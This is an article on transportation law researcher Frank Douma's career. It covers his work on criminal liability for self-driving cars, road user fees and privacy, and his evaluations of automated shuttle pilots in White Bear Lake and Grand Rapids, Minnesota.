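# Frank Douma: career and research in transportation law and policy

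## Education, early jobs and posts at the University of Minnesota

Frank Douma is a lawyer and transportation policy researcher at the University of Minnesota's Humphrey School of Public Affairs. He has worked there since 1999 and now directs state and local policy and outreach for one of its research institutes. Most of his work concerns how new transportation technologies fit with existing laws and public agencies. These technologies include self-driving vehicles (also termed "autonomous" or "automated" in his texts), in which a computer does the driving for all or part of a trip. He previously worked on electronic tolling, speed cameras and telework, which removes the need to commute.

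Engineers can build traffic cameras and toll readers without settling the legal questions these devices raise. A camera that photographs a speeding car captures a license plate but not always the driver, so a legislature has to decide whom to fine. A toll reader records where a car was and when, so somebody has to decide who may see the record. *State and Local Policy*, a Humphrey School of Public Affairs description of the group that Douma leads, makes a general case for such research on the grounds that governments nearly always write policy in reaction to existing technology, so their rules can hold back the benefits of newer technology unless policymakers understand where it is heading.

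### From Ashford to the railway

Douma graduated in political science from Grinnell College, a liberal arts college in Iowa, in 1992. He had long been interested in transportation but had not known he could make a career of studying it, he said in *Get to know Frank Douma* (2019), an interview that RRC, a college in Winnipeg, published before he spoke at its vehicle technology conference. He learned otherwise during an internship in the summer after his third year, when he spent eight weeks in southeast England studying how the opening of the Channel Tunnel would affect the Borough of Ashford. Ashford was a railway town, and in Douma's account it became the only rail stop between London and the tunnel.

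He says this exposure to "planning as a practice" led him to graduate school, although neither of his graduate degrees is in planning. He learned planning in jobs and, later, by teaching it. His Humphrey School of Public Affairs staff profile, *Frank Douma*, lists a master's degree in public affairs in 1995 and a law degree in 1996, both from the University of Minnesota. His master's thesis dealt with international air safety standards.

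The Ashford work also helped him get a post as a student research assistant at the Humphrey School, where he joined a project on the possible environmental effects of "Intelligent Vehicle/Highway Systems". The field, now called intelligent transportation systems (ITS), applies communications, sensors and computers to roads and vehicles. For example, a roadside reader can charge a toll to a passing car, or a screen can show a dispatcher where each bus is. Such systems could help or harm the environment, because smoother traffic burns less fuel per mile but easier driving can also tempt people to drive more.

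Many environmentalists and others who cared about social justice also doubted at the time that the new systems would help people who could not afford a car or could not drive. Douma told RRC that he had looked ever since for ways to use technology to help those people, an interest that later drew him to self-driving vehicles.

As he neared graduation and in the years after it, he turned the student project into jobs with the Metropolitan Airports Commission, the Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT) and Canadian Pacific Railway. The commission is the public body that runs the main airport of Minneapolis and Saint Paul and several smaller ones nearby. MnDOT builds and maintains the state's highways and has since often sponsored his research. Canadian Pacific was a private freight company with lines through Minnesota. His curriculum vitae dates only the railway job, to 1998 and 1999.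 The three jobs gave him experience at a regional authority, a state agency and a business, an unusual range for someone only a few years out of law school.

### Posts since 1999

Douma returned to the Humphrey School in 1999 as a research fellow in the State and Local Policy Program (SLPP), which he had worked with as a student. He became its associate director in 2005 and its director in October 2015. He was the second director of the program, which began in 1991.

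SLPP was a research group that studied how changes in technology, the workplace and the world economy affect communities. Its researchers wrote for officials and citizens as much as for other academics. Much of their work was on transportation, including its environmental effects and the use of congestion pricing, under which drivers pay more to use a road when it is busy. The group also became known in economic development for its studies of industry clusters, which are groups of related companies in one region that share suppliers, skilled workers and know-how.

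The SLPP name is no longer used, but the program's work continues as the state and local policy research of the Institute for Urban and Regional Infrastructure Finance (IURIF), also at the Humphrey School. Douma has directed that research and the institute's outreach since 2021. He still held the post in August 2026, according to *Frank Douma*, a University of Minnesota profile on the website of one of his research programs.

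IURIF's other half studies how state and local governments raise and divide the revenue that pays for infrastructure, according to the Humphrey School of Public Affairs' *fiscal research*. This revenue comes from taxes, user fees, and partnerships in which a private company finances or runs a public facility. The researchers also study capital budgeting, which is how a government plans its spending on things that last for decades, and how that spending affects local economies. Their work extends well beyond roads to stormwater, public pensions and the finances of Native nations. The school's *Institute for Urban and Regional Infrastructure Finance Leadership* lists one director for state and local policy and another for fiscal research. Camila Fonseca-Sarmiento holds the fiscal post, and the University of Minnesota's staff list, *People*, names Zhirong "Jerry" Zhao as the institute's founder.

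The recent fiscal work includes a report series from the Volcker Alliance, a nonprofit concerned with public administration. The series, whose chief researcher is Fonseca-Sarmiento, warns that American states face a $1 trillion gap in infrastructure maintenance, as the Humphrey School of Public Affairs' Institute for Urban and Regional Infrastructure Finance reported in October 2025. This work is not closely related to self-driving cars, but SLPP's older subjects fit such an institute fairly well, since a toll lane is both a technology and a source of public revenue.

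Douma is also a research scholar at the Center for Transportation Studies (CTS), a separate University of Minnesota center that supports transportation research across departments. A question about a road may need an engineer, an economist and a lawyer, and CTS helps bring them together. The title is an affiliation alongside his main job, and his office is at the Humphrey School.

### Research on sponsors' money

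Douma has never held a tenured or tenure-track position. A tenured professor has a permanent post, and the university normally pays most of the salary in return for teaching and research. Researchers outside that system depend much more on sponsors. An agency that wants a question studied signs a contract with the university, which pays for the time of staff and students. A principal investigator is responsible for the project and divides the work among them. By the time the sponsor receives the final report, the team needs another contract.

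Douma told RRC that he had been able to find new research opportunities for nearly twenty years because he understood bureaucratic politics and because of what courses on Tolstoy and Dostoevsky had taught him about the meaning of life.

The Center for Transportation Studies' *Frank Douma* lists nearly seventy of his projects. Twelve belong to Transportation Policy and Economic Competitiveness, a program that Minnesota's legislature funded in 2013 and that appears on the list in almost every year up to fiscal year 2026. Its researchers study how innovations in transportation contribute to the state's economy, and they update a public database of Minnesota transportation finance each year.

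Only four entries have automated, autonomous or connected vehicles in their titles. Titles are a rough guide, because some of the work on self-driving vehicles took place inside broader programs. A 2017 task force on the subject, for example, was run jointly with the competitiveness program. Still, someone who knows Douma only from articles about driverless cars would overestimate how much time he spends on the subject.

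Many of the other projects concerned traffic law and its enforcement. Three dealt with speed cameras, officially called automated speed enforcement, covering the issues they raise, their potential in Minnesota, and stakeholders' conflicting views. Others examined the effect of exempting minor speeding violations and the results of the state's primary seat belt law, which allows police to stop a driver solely for not wearing a seat belt. Two more projects examined privacy law and location tracking, and led to his articles on the subject.

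Another large share of Douma's work concerns pricing and commuting. He worked on public outreach for an extension of MnPASS, Minnesota's system of express lanes that solo drivers can pay to enter, and on the success of bus-only shoulder lanes, which let buses pass stalled traffic. At a group of parking ramps in Minneapolis, the Parking FlexPass project combined parking and transit options so that commuters didn't have to commit to one or the other. SLPP worked with the state government and the Metropolitan Council, the regional planning agency for the Twin Cities, to develop eWorkPlace, a set of resources for employers who wanted to start or promote telecommuting. Its researchers also collaborated on Project STRIDE, a study of how well telework would meet the needs of employees with disabilities.

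Several other projects gathered the views of manufacturers in different MnDOT districts on the transportation system, applying the industry cluster idea to highway planning. Another used arts and culture to lessen the effects of highway construction in the small town of Lanesboro, and one concerned the distribution of the state's e-bike rebate.

MnDOT is the most frequent sponsor of this work. In 2023 it published two reports with Douma as first author, one on using highway land and the airspace above it to reconnect communities, the other on whether managed lanes, where the operator controls access by price or vehicle type, treat different groups of people fairly. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency, funded a 2022 paper on equity in self-driving vehicle policies that he wrote with Katie Emory, a Humphrey School graduate, and Professor Jason Cao. Research for a highway department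 goes to people who can act on it, but the department also has a large say in which questions the researcher studies. This may account for some of the variety in Douma's topics.

### Road user fees and the 2022 award

His best-recognized project outside self-driving vehicles came from a problem with the fuel tax. American governments pay for roads partly by taxing each gallon of fuel, so drivers of more efficient cars pay less to use the same road. For example, if the tax is 30 cents a gallon, the driver of a car that gets 15 miles per gallon pays two cents a mile, the driver of one that gets 30 pays one cent, and the driver of a battery-electric car pays nothing. As cars become more efficient, the tax raises less money for the same amount of traffic. A distance-based fee charges drivers by the mile instead, but someone has to count the miles, which raises questions about cost and privacy.

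Douma first worked on a plan for a trial of a distance-based fee and then led the trial, the Minnesota Distance-Based Fee Demonstration, as principal investigator. The team tested how the fee could work in the fleets of two car-sharing services, HOURCAR and Zipcar. A shared fleet is a convenient place to start because one company is responsible for many cars and its customers already expect a bill for each trip. A later project looked at whether carmakers' built-in systems could supply the mileage data, which would make extra equipment unnecessary.

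The demonstration, for which Douma led the university's side of the partnership, won the 2022 Robert C. Johns Research Partnership Award. The Center for Transportation Studies (CTS) gives this prize each year to a team whose members have combined different kinds of expertise to make a significant difference in transportation, according to the center's *Robert C. Johns Research Partnership Award*. Johns, a former CTS director, had championed research that crossed disciplines. The Humphrey School of Public Affairs' *Transportation Researchers Win CTS Award* (2022) lists the school's winners as Douma, Meredith Benesh, Fonseca-Sarmiento, Adeel Lari, Lee Munnich, Zhao and Raihana Zeerak. The wider team also included people from MnDOT and the two car-sharing services, according to the CTS newsletter published after the May 9 awards luncheon.

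### Teaching and professional service

Douma has taught urban planning at the Humphrey School and coordinated its Master of Urban and Regional Planning. He was coordinator when Governor Mark Dayton formed a state advisory council on autonomous vehicles and the University of Minnesota offered him to reporters as one of its experts. The Humphrey School of Public Affairs' *Master of Urban and Regional Planning Faculty* still lists his present post, and according to his staff profile, he reviews applicants for the doctoral program. He does not have a planning degree, but planners spend much of their day on zoning codes, environmental reviews and public hearings, where legal training is useful.

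Outside the university, Douma has served on committees of the Transportation Research Board, the part of the US National Academies where researchers and transportation officials review papers and decide what needs study. He has also advised state officials and testified to Minnesota legislators on self-driving vehicles.

Reporters have quoted Douma in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and two small Minnesota newspapers, the *Fergus Falls Daily Journal* and the *White Bear Press*. He told RRC that, as director of the State and Local Policy Program, he was proudest of being quoted in the small papers.

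## From privacy law to the 2012 article on criminal liability

Douma's legal writing on self-driving vehicles grew out of earlier work on the electronics that carmakers and road agencies were adding to ordinary cars. In 2001 he published an article with Hedblom on wireless communications in vehicles. He then wrote three articles on intelligent transportation systems and privacy, with Jordan Deckenbach in 2009, Sarah Aue in 2011, and Tom Garry and Stephen Simon in 2013.

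*The Challenge of ITS for the Law of Privacy* (2009) mainly argues that intelligent transportation systems strain a body of law that grew up around older ways of watching people. American courts had long given drivers little privacy on public roads. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police had hidden a radio beeper in a drum of chemicals and followed it by car from Minnesota to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone along the road could have seen the car go by. Following one car that way takes several officers much of a day, while toll readers can log every car at almost no extra cost. A rule based on what a passer-by might see gives little guidance on how to treat years of such records.

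Aue, a legal researcher at the university, also wrote the criminal liability article with Douma, under the name Sarah Aue Palodichuk. In the opening footnote of *Criminal Liability Issues Created by Autonomous Vehicles* (2012), Douma and Palodichuk thank Garry for research help and the US Department of Transportation for its support, provided through the university's ITS Institute. Privacy and criminal liability are more closely related than they may seem, because a record of where a car went, and of who or what was driving it, can threaten an innocent person's privacy but also clear her of a charge.

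### Four kinds of offense

The article came out of a January 2012 symposium and appeared in the *Santa Clara Law Review* late that year. Nevada was then the only U.S. state to have authorized self-driving vehicles, so its new regulations were the only ones the authors could examine. The article opens with a driver's excuse: "But Officer, it wasn't my fault . . . the car did it!" Traffic law assumes that the person in the driver's seat controls the car. If that person does not, the excuse may be true, but whether it helps depends on the offense.

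Douma and Palodichuk sort offenses into four groups:

- **Strict liability.** The state has to prove only the act. Speeding, parking violations and driving without proof of insurance belong here.
- **Intent.** The state must also prove a guilty state of mind, or *mens rea*. The main example is criminal vehicular homicide. "Intent" is a loose label, since this crime often rests on negligence.
- **Control of the vehicle.** The offense or legal duty depends on a person's having control. Under implied consent laws, for example, anyone who operates a vehicle on a public road has agreed in advance to an alcohol test if police suspect drunk driving.
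- **Owner's liability for a driver.** In Minnesota, prosecutors can charge a car's owner with a misdemeanor if the car passes a school bus with its stop sign out, whoever was driving. Many cities with speed or red-light cameras likewise mail the ticket to the owner.

The authors expect offenses of control to cause developers the most trouble. A single statute can fall into more than one group. Minnesota's vehicular homicide law at the time covered both driving with an alcohol concentration of 0.08 or more, which requires no proof of fault, and driving in a grossly negligent manner, which does.

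### Passenger mode and auto-pilot mode

Liability then depends largely on what the person in the car still has to do. In what Douma and Palodichuk call passenger mode, she has nothing to do after setting a destination. She can fall asleep in the driver's seat, or get out at her office and send the car to park. They propose that traffic laws distinguish between merely operating a vehicle and "operating a vehicle in a meaningful way", which she is not doing. Manufacturers would program the car to obey every traffic rule, so any violation would be a malfunction. A court could not find the rider negligent in the usual sense, and anyone the car hurt could sue the manufacturer.

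This seems to overlook that a car can also break a rule by design. An engineer might let it cross a solid line to get around a parked truck, or keep up with traffic moving slightly above the limit. It would be wrong to call that behavior a "malfunction", because someone chose it.

In auto-pilot mode, the car drives, but the person can override it and take control. The law must then define when she has to do so. It could require her only to respond when the car sounds an alert, or to watch the road throughout and prevent any violation. Under either duty, she could commit a crime by failing to take over when she should or by taking over badly. The stricter duty removes much of the point of the car, since she can no longer text or sleep. The lighter duty preserves those benefits but leaves her to make sense of an emergency she has not watched develop.

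A driver might also switch off a working system to speed. Existing law covers this if the prosecutor can prove who was driving, so the authors want developers to provide a "time stamp". Suppose police clock a car at 85 miles an hour at 9:14 p.m. If the car's log shows that the person took over at 9:12, the prosecutor has a case. If it shows no override all evening, the person has an affirmative defense, which a defendant has to raise and support.

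Police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a man in a self-driving car for speeding, and he said he was not responsible (Blyn, 2026). By the 2012 article's reasoning, his excuse would fail if the car required its driver to supervise it at all times.

### A drunk owner rides home

The override is hardest to deal with when alcohol is involved. Suppose a woman leaves a bar with an alcohol concentration of 0.12, sits in the driver's seat of her car and tells it to take her home. The car drives perfectly and she touches nothing, but she could still be guilty of drunk driving if the override is available.

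This is because courts have read "control" to cover far more than driving. Douma and Palodichuk give the extreme example of a drunk driver napping in the passenger seat of a car stopped at the side of the road, with the keys in a pocket. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a similar conviction in *State v. Fleck* (2010), where police had found a man asleep behind the wheel of his parked car with the keys in the console. The car would not start when officers later tried it. Courts read the word this way so that police can step in before a drunk person sets off. She is in control if she could take charge of the car, and an override lets her do so at any moment.

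Now suppose she presses a button marked "I'm drunk, take me home", which locks the override until the car reaches her house. A built-in breathalyzer could also lock it. Such devices now keep a drunk person's car from starting, but this one would let the car drive and only stop her from taking over. She has no more power over the trip than a passenger in a taxi, so the usual reason for finding control no longer applies.

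Even so, the authors think that legislators will probably have to write an exemption for such cars. Their caution is sensible, because she owns the car and started the trip, and a court that convicts a sleeping man might also convict her despite the disabled override. Disabling the override also means that she cannot rescue herself if the car fails. The scheme therefore depends on a car that can stop itself safely, which Nevada's regulations already required when a driver could not take over.

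Parents may also send children to soccer practice alone in a driverless car, so states will have to decide whether anyone in it needs a license. The authors also worry about "learned incompetence", in which people get so used to a car that makes no mistakes that nobody aboard can handle an emergency.

### Hackers, empty cars and the police

Douma and Palodichuk compare hacking into a car and taking it over to car theft or, if someone is aboard, to carjacking. The hacker is plainly guilty of a crime, but they are less clear about the occupant's responsibility. They note that people don't necessarily expect a carjacking victim to defy the carjacker, yet they conclude that a person with a working override probably keeps the final responsibility for safety. The carjacking comparison seems to favor the occupant more than their conclusion does.

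Criminals could also send out an empty car to carry contraband or do harm, leaving police no driver to arrest. The authors again mainly propose keeping a record. The law could require the car to store its instructions and a code identifying whoever entered them. They concede that this puts innocent people's privacy at risk and suggest that the process for deleting the data be transparent.

They are wary of letting police stop cars by remote control, since such a stop may be a "seizure" under the Fourth Amendment and a dishonest officer could abuse the power. They would limit its use to cases such as imminent danger to life. If the occupant has an override, requiring her to pull over herself seems more reasonable. Courts would also have to decide whether a car's data can serve as evidence on its own or only if a witness vouches for it.

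### The Uber crash

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The computer was driving, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel as safety driver. Herzberg's death was the country's first involving a self-driving vehicle, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

Jones Day's *Arizona Autonomous Vehicle* (2019) explains that another county reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had once taken part in a safety campaign with Uber. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote on March 4, 2019, that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She returned the case to the Phoenix-area prosecutors to decide about the driver, and recommended that an expert work out what a person in the driver's seat would or should have seen that night.

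Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded not guilty. By then, according to *Back-Up Driver of Autonomous Vehicle Charged With Negligent Homicide of Pedestrian* (Brasuell, 2020), the National Transportation Safety Board had found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was visually distracted. The board also faulted Uber for poor oversight of its safety drivers. Her lawyers argued that she had followed the company's instructions. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, with no jail time.

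This outcome fits the 2012 article fairly well. Vasquez was in auto-pilot mode with the heavy duty to watch throughout, and the article had warned that a person who fails to override when obliged to could face criminal charges. Uber reached a civil settlement with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. The case is weak evidence for the other half of the article's scheme, because there was a human at the wheel to blame and prosecutors never had to decide how to handle a death in passenger mode. The plea bargain also meant that no jury weighed Vasquez's share of the fault against Uber's.

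### Whether a maker can be guilty

Later scholars have been less willing to leave the manufacturer's liability to the civil courts. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) cite Douma and Palodichuk in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, which compares German and American law. They conclude that punishing the car makes no sense because it has no conscience and cannot understand punishment. They then consider the criminal liability of the people who make, program or own it.

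Gless and colleagues argue that the unpredictability of a car that learns from data creates a duty of care and does not excuse its manufacturer, just as a zoo manager who lets out a tiger cannot excuse himself by saying that tigers are wild. Under German law, a company may sell such a car, but its managers must monitor accident reports and, if necessary, issue warnings or recall the product. Managers who fail to act can be guilty of negligent or even intentional injury or homicide. In the United States, a manufacturer could face criminal liability for a gross deviation from reasonable care.

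On this view, a malfunction may prompt a criminal investigation. The three authors do not want to punish every fault, though, because makers might then abandon a technology that could save lives. They would spare a company that tests thoroughly, monitors its cars and reacts at once to reports of harm, and would have society accept the remaining risk. Their position on a freak failure in a well-tested car is therefore close to that of Douma and Palodichuk, since it would not be a crime but might support a civil claim. The difference matters when a company knows about a dangerous fault and keeps its cars on the road. The later article has the better argument here, because if civil claims were the only recourse, the company could treat deaths as a business cost.

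Westbrook (2017), in *The Google Made Me Do It*, takes the opposite approach to small offenses. Under his scheme of "products culpability", the human operator is liable for simple infractions even if she is more of a passenger than a driver. She is also liable for strict liability offenses but can seek repayment from the manufacturer. Liability for intent-based crimes depends on the person's state of mind, and the manufacturer may be liable for negligent homicide if the facts support it. Police would find this scheme easy to apply, but it would punish people for acts they could not have prevented, which the "meaningful way" test avoids.

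William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, examined the cases between full driver control and full automation in JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023). They use the levels of automation that SAE, an engineering body, set after Douma's article. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and controls its speed, but the driver must stay vigilant. At Level 3, the driver may read a book but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car needs no human intervention. Levels 2 and 3 roughly match auto-pilot mode with heavy and light driver duties, and Level 4 matches passenger mode. Uber's car was a Level 4 design, but during testing its safety driver had the duties of a Level 2 driver.

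Widen and Koopman point out that a maker's label does not bind a court. A judge could hold a driver who was reading a book responsible for a crash even though the manual allowed it. They also raise the problem of crashes just after the car requests a takeover. A European standard gives the driver ten seconds to respond, but the car may already have put her in a position from which no reasonable driver could recover. If she is not liable, they ask whether the maker should be. They fault the prosecutors in the Uber case, and in a similar one involving a Tesla, for ignoring "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works.

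### Answers in statute

Legislators have since answered several of the article's questions, though their answers vary by jurisdiction. In 2017, Texas made the owner of the automated driving system its operator, whether or not the owner is in the car. Michigan's law of December 2016 allowed self-driving cars on public roads but did not address criminal liability, as Westbrook notes. In August 2026, China's cabinet submitted a draft traffic law, described in Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving*. Under the draft, the manufacturer or importer is responsible for violations while self-driving is active, but the driver remains responsible if the car only assists with driving.

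The time stamp has been the most successful of the proposals. Since 2017, Germany has required cars with advanced automation to record the time and place whenever control passes between driver and system, and whenever the system prompts the driver to take over. United Nations rules for automated lane keeping call for a similar record.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to the distinction between passenger and auto-pilot modes. The government plans to bring the Act's main provisions into force in 2027. A person who could take over is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but she must be fit to drive and respond to a request to take over. On a journey that needs no such person, everyone aboard is a passenger and a licensed company is responsible. The drunk owner would therefore be safe from prosecution only on a journey that doesn't need someone who could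 take over, much as Douma and Palodichuk proposed.

American police still have trouble enforcing traffic law when a car has no driver to ticket. California has let officers send the manufacturer a notice of the violation since July 2026, but police and states were still working out how to punish driverless car companies that September, according to DeGeurin's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (2026). In late 2025, the law was also unsettled in Minnesota, Douma's own state. It did not ban self-driving vehicles but assumed a human driver, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in an op-ed summarized in the University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Authors Op-Ed in Star Tribune* (2025).

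## Studies and shuttle trials for people who cannot drive

Douma told RRC that the "breakthrough opportunity" for people who cannot drive or cannot afford a car, an older concern of his, came when Google's project revived talk of self-driving cars. People could get an affordable ride when they wanted one, without having to own a car or be able to drive. When Governor Dayton formed his advisory council, Douma went further, saying in a University of Minnesota statement that "physical, financial or other disabilities" would no longer have to mean less mobility than other people have.

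### The 2017 article on access

In *The Legal Obligations, Obstacles, and Opportunities for Automated and Connected Vehicles*, Douma, Lari and Andersen (2017) argue that this will not happen by itself, because manufacturers have little reason to design for anything but private ownership. Besides older and disabled people, they consider undocumented immigrants, who cannot get a driver's license in many states, and former prisoners who have lost the papers they need to apply for one. They assume full automation, since a person who cannot drive gains little from a car that may need her to take over.

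Governments already have legal duties to some people who cannot drive. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires public transit agencies to serve people with disabilities. In *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), the Supreme Court held that keeping people with mental disabilities in institutions when they could live in the community can be unlawful discrimination. The authors concede that the case did not directly concern transportation, but they read it as requiring publicly funded transit to accommodate disabled riders. That seems to stretch the ruling, and the Act's own transit rules are a stronger basis for this requirement. Minnesota law also told MnDOT to plan for meeting 90 percent of the state's transit needs by July 2025.

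A self-driving car may not help a disabled person who cannot get into it. In 2012, Google released a video of its car taking Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, to a dry cleaner and a taco restaurant. Mahan could walk to the car and sit down, but a wheelchair user needs a ramp and somewhere to secure the chair. Douma and colleagues knew of no self-driving prototype that a wheelchair user could easily enter. They pointed to an Australian company that cuts rear entrances into ordinary cars and proposed tax incentives for manufacturers that design for disabled passengers.

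The article then compares private ownership with shared fleets. A family that owned a self-driving car could send it to work with a parent, call it home to take a child to school, and use it for a grandmother's medical appointment. But many people who cannot drive could not afford the car. A fleet would let them pay by the trip, and if a transit agency ran it, the agency's duties to disabled riders would probably apply to every vehicle. The article favors fleets for these reasons, although 58 percent of respondents in a Florida survey liked the idea of owning a self-driving car and 24 percent liked the idea of sharing one. The respondents were older, better educated and better off than Floridians in general, so the survey is poor evidence of what low-income riders want.

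Fleets could also exclude some people. In 2015, 36 percent of American adults had no smartphone to order a ride with, and many undocumented immigrants had no bank account to pay from. The authors therefore suggest fixed pickup points and a way to pay without a credit card. Empty cars driving to their next passenger would also add traffic.

The article's weakest claim is that a fleet would make paratransit unnecessary. Paratransit is the on-demand van service that agencies run for people whose disabilities prevent them from using ordinary buses, and each trip costs at least three times as much as a fixed-route trip. Much of that money pays for drivers, but they also lower the ramp, strap down wheelchairs and may help frail passengers to the door, which a computer that only drives cannot do.

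### Asking people about vehicles they have not used

Douma and his colleagues also studied what residents of the Twin Cities' eastern suburbs expected from self-driving vehicles. Participants worried that the vehicles would repeat existing disparities because private manufacturers were leading their development, according to the Center for Transportation Studies' *Automated vehicles could increase accessibility for Twin Cities east metro*. They wanted public policy to encourage or force manufacturers to address the problem. Douma called this perhaps the study's most notable lesson. Erika Shepard, a former Humphrey School research assistant, was the lead author.

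Shepard also worked with Wu, Douma and Cao on a 2020 study that used Twin Cities focus groups to consider what self-driving vehicles would mean for transit. Wu, Cao and Douma followed it in 2021 with a study of people already poorly served by the transportation system. Focus groups are useful for studying an unfamiliar technology because someone who relies on a wheelchair or a bus pass may raise a problem that no researcher would have put in a questionnaire. But they involve too few people to show how common a problem is, and people are not very good at predicting how they would use a service that does not exist yet.

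The 2022 review of equity in self-driving vehicle policies, by Emory, Douma and Cao, avoids that difficulty because it examines written policies. Such a review can show which groups governments have overlooked, but finding out whether a policy got anyone a ride required running vehicles.

### Bear Tracks in White Bear Lake

*Scenarios and Justification for Automated Vehicle Demonstration in Rural Minnesota* (Douma and Petersen, 2019) sets out plans for shuttle trials in Fergus Falls, a town of about 14,000 people in western Minnesota, and White Bear Lake, a suburb of Saint Paul. Both routes were under two miles long and avoided left turns, which are hard for a self-driving vehicle because it has to judge gaps in oncoming traffic.

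Only White Bear Lake, the suburb, got its shuttle. *AV Demonstrations in Small Town Minnesota* (Kissel and Tomares, 2023) explains why, drawing partly on conversations with Douma. In Fergus Falls, the researchers worked only with city staff, chiefly a helpful city engineer, and the project ended with the study. In White Bear Lake, a member of the chamber of commerce took up the idea and persuaded other local leaders. They brought in a transit manager and a consulting firm, and then won a MnDOT grant.

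The result was Bear Tracks, a free electric shuttle that began service in August 2022. It ran along 1.5 miles of mostly residential streets at 10 to 12 miles an hour, with room for 11 seated passengers and one in a wheelchair. The Star Tribune reported at the launch that the four stops were a YMCA, an assisted living building, a senior housing complex and a day program for adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities. An attendant was always aboard. Douma told the newspaper that improving mobility and access had been a priority for the city from the start.

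Bear Tracks closed in the summer of 2023, a little ahead of schedule. The director of Newtrax, which operated the shuttle, said the manufacturer had changed hands and restructured, leaving nobody to provide the technical support the shuttle needed (National Center for Mobility Management, *Driverless shuttle comes to end of road*, 2023). A town that depends on a single start-up for its vehicle can lose the service suddenly, and disabled riders have the fewest alternatives when that happens.

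The trial cost MnDOT $897,000, according to its *White Bear Lake Automated Shuttle Pilot* (2024). The shuttle was scheduled to run only four hours a day on weekdays, so the state paid roughly $900 for each scheduled hour. Some of that money paid for setup and research that a permanent service would not need. The organizers told NCITE (2022), a regional group of transportation engineers, that they planned to count riders and uses of the wheelchair ramp. But MnDOT was still evaluating the trial in November 2024, and its summary has no ridership figure. Bear Tracks therefore offers little evidence on whether a self-driving shuttle helps the people along its route.

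### goMARTI in Grand Rapids

The rural trial that Douma and Petersen had wanted took place in Grand Rapids, a northern Minnesota town of about 11,000, but it did not grow directly out of their plan. Local advocates, including Myrna Peterson, a wheelchair user who co-founded the nonprofit Mobility Mania, had spent years looking for better transportation. They and the city joined the consulting firm The PLUM Catalyst and May Mobility, a Michigan company that makes self-driving systems, in seeking money for a trial. In October 2022 they started a service called goMARTI, short for Minnesota's Autonomous Rural Transit Initiative.

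Douma had already worked on a 2009 study of transportation in the surrounding county, Itasca, and later on studies of its school buses and of street design in Grand Rapids. In 2017, when he was leading a task force on access to self-driving vehicles across the state, the county sheriff told reporters that the vehicles could give people with limited mobility "some freedoms that we take for granted", according to Claims Journal (2017). Douma evaluated goMARTI for MnDOT with Evelyn Weiner, a Humphrey School colleague.

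A goMARTI passenger books a trip by app or phone, walks to one of about 70 stops and rides directly to another, whereas Bear Tracks followed a fixed line. The pilot used five Toyota minivans, three of them with a rear ramp for one wheelchair. The team wanted electric vans but could not find a suitable one, because the battery usually sits in the part of the floor that a ramp conversion removes. All rides were free. MnDOT, the city, the county, a regional development agency and the Blandin Foundation shared the costs. MnDOT's *goMARTI* (2025), the project's final report, gives no total cost for this first phase.

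The vans drove themselves 30.5 percent of the time in January 2023 and around 90 percent of the time throughout 2024. May Mobility adapted them to steer around snowbanks, and the dispatch system began to favor main roads, which the city plows first. The laser sensors still do not work below zero degrees Fahrenheit, so a person has to do all the driving in that weather. The pilot had two minor collisions in about 225,000 miles, and the project team attributed neither to the automation. A scooter rider ran into the back of one van, and a driver rear-ended another at a railroad crossing.

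### Who rode

goMARTI carried 18,698 passengers in its first 27 months. Ridership doubled from 5,685 in 2023 to 11,566 in 2024. Only 891 people ever booked and completed a ride, however, so the total reflects a fairly small group who rode often.

Many of goMARTI's riders were the people Douma had hoped to reach. For *The Grand Iron Range CAV Initiative*, Douma and Weiner (2024) interviewed local officials and project partners, held focus groups and analyzed post-trip rider surveys. They concluded that goMARTI was meeting needs identified in earlier studies, and that riders who could not drive or lacked dependable access to a car mostly liked it. Riders who complained wanted longer hours, a larger service area, and stops at particular buildings instead of on the street.

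This evidence is encouraging but not very independent. Douma had helped write several of the studies that set those goals, and MnDOT led the trial and paid for the evaluation. The project's partners wrote the final report. Its 99 percent satisfaction rate comes from app users who had completed a ride, only 15 percent of whom left a rating. The rate would not include people who gave up on the app or could not reach a stop.

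The ridership data are more mixed. By the end of May 2024, goMARTI had carried more than 10,000 riders and given more than 750 wheelchair-accessible rides, according to the Center for Transportation Studies' *The goMARTI Self-Driving Shuttle Pilot Program*. Wheelchair users made up perhaps 7 percent of the traffic, a substantial share for a group that usually has few options. But only 41 percent of riders said they did not mainly travel by personal vehicle, so most probably had some use of a car, although those without one may well have taken more of the trips.

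Disabled and older riders told the team that they often had trouble walking to a stop. Some could not manage a city block, and snowbanks blocked even short routes. The team had spread the stops around town to be impartial, but it moved several to the doors of senior housing and a clinic. The service made a large difference in some people's lives. One rider with a brain injury had stopped going to therapy and medical visits because the local bus was too unpredictable. The rider wrote that goMARTI had got them to six appointments.

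Riders booked about 14 percent of rides through a local call center, which supports the 2017 article's warning about services that require a smartphone. Call volume grew along with ridership, so phone booking was not just for new riders.

### Attendants, subsidy and critics

In Grand Rapids, a trained operator sat in the driver's seat of every van, ready to take over. In 2017, Douma had predicted that self-driving vehicles could be on the road by 2025 or 2030 and could save Minnesota's 41 rural transit systems money on recruiting and paying drivers, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Driverless taxis now operate in several large cities, in line with his dates. The Grand Rapids project, however, hired around twenty people, and its vans carried an average of 1.3 riders per service hour.

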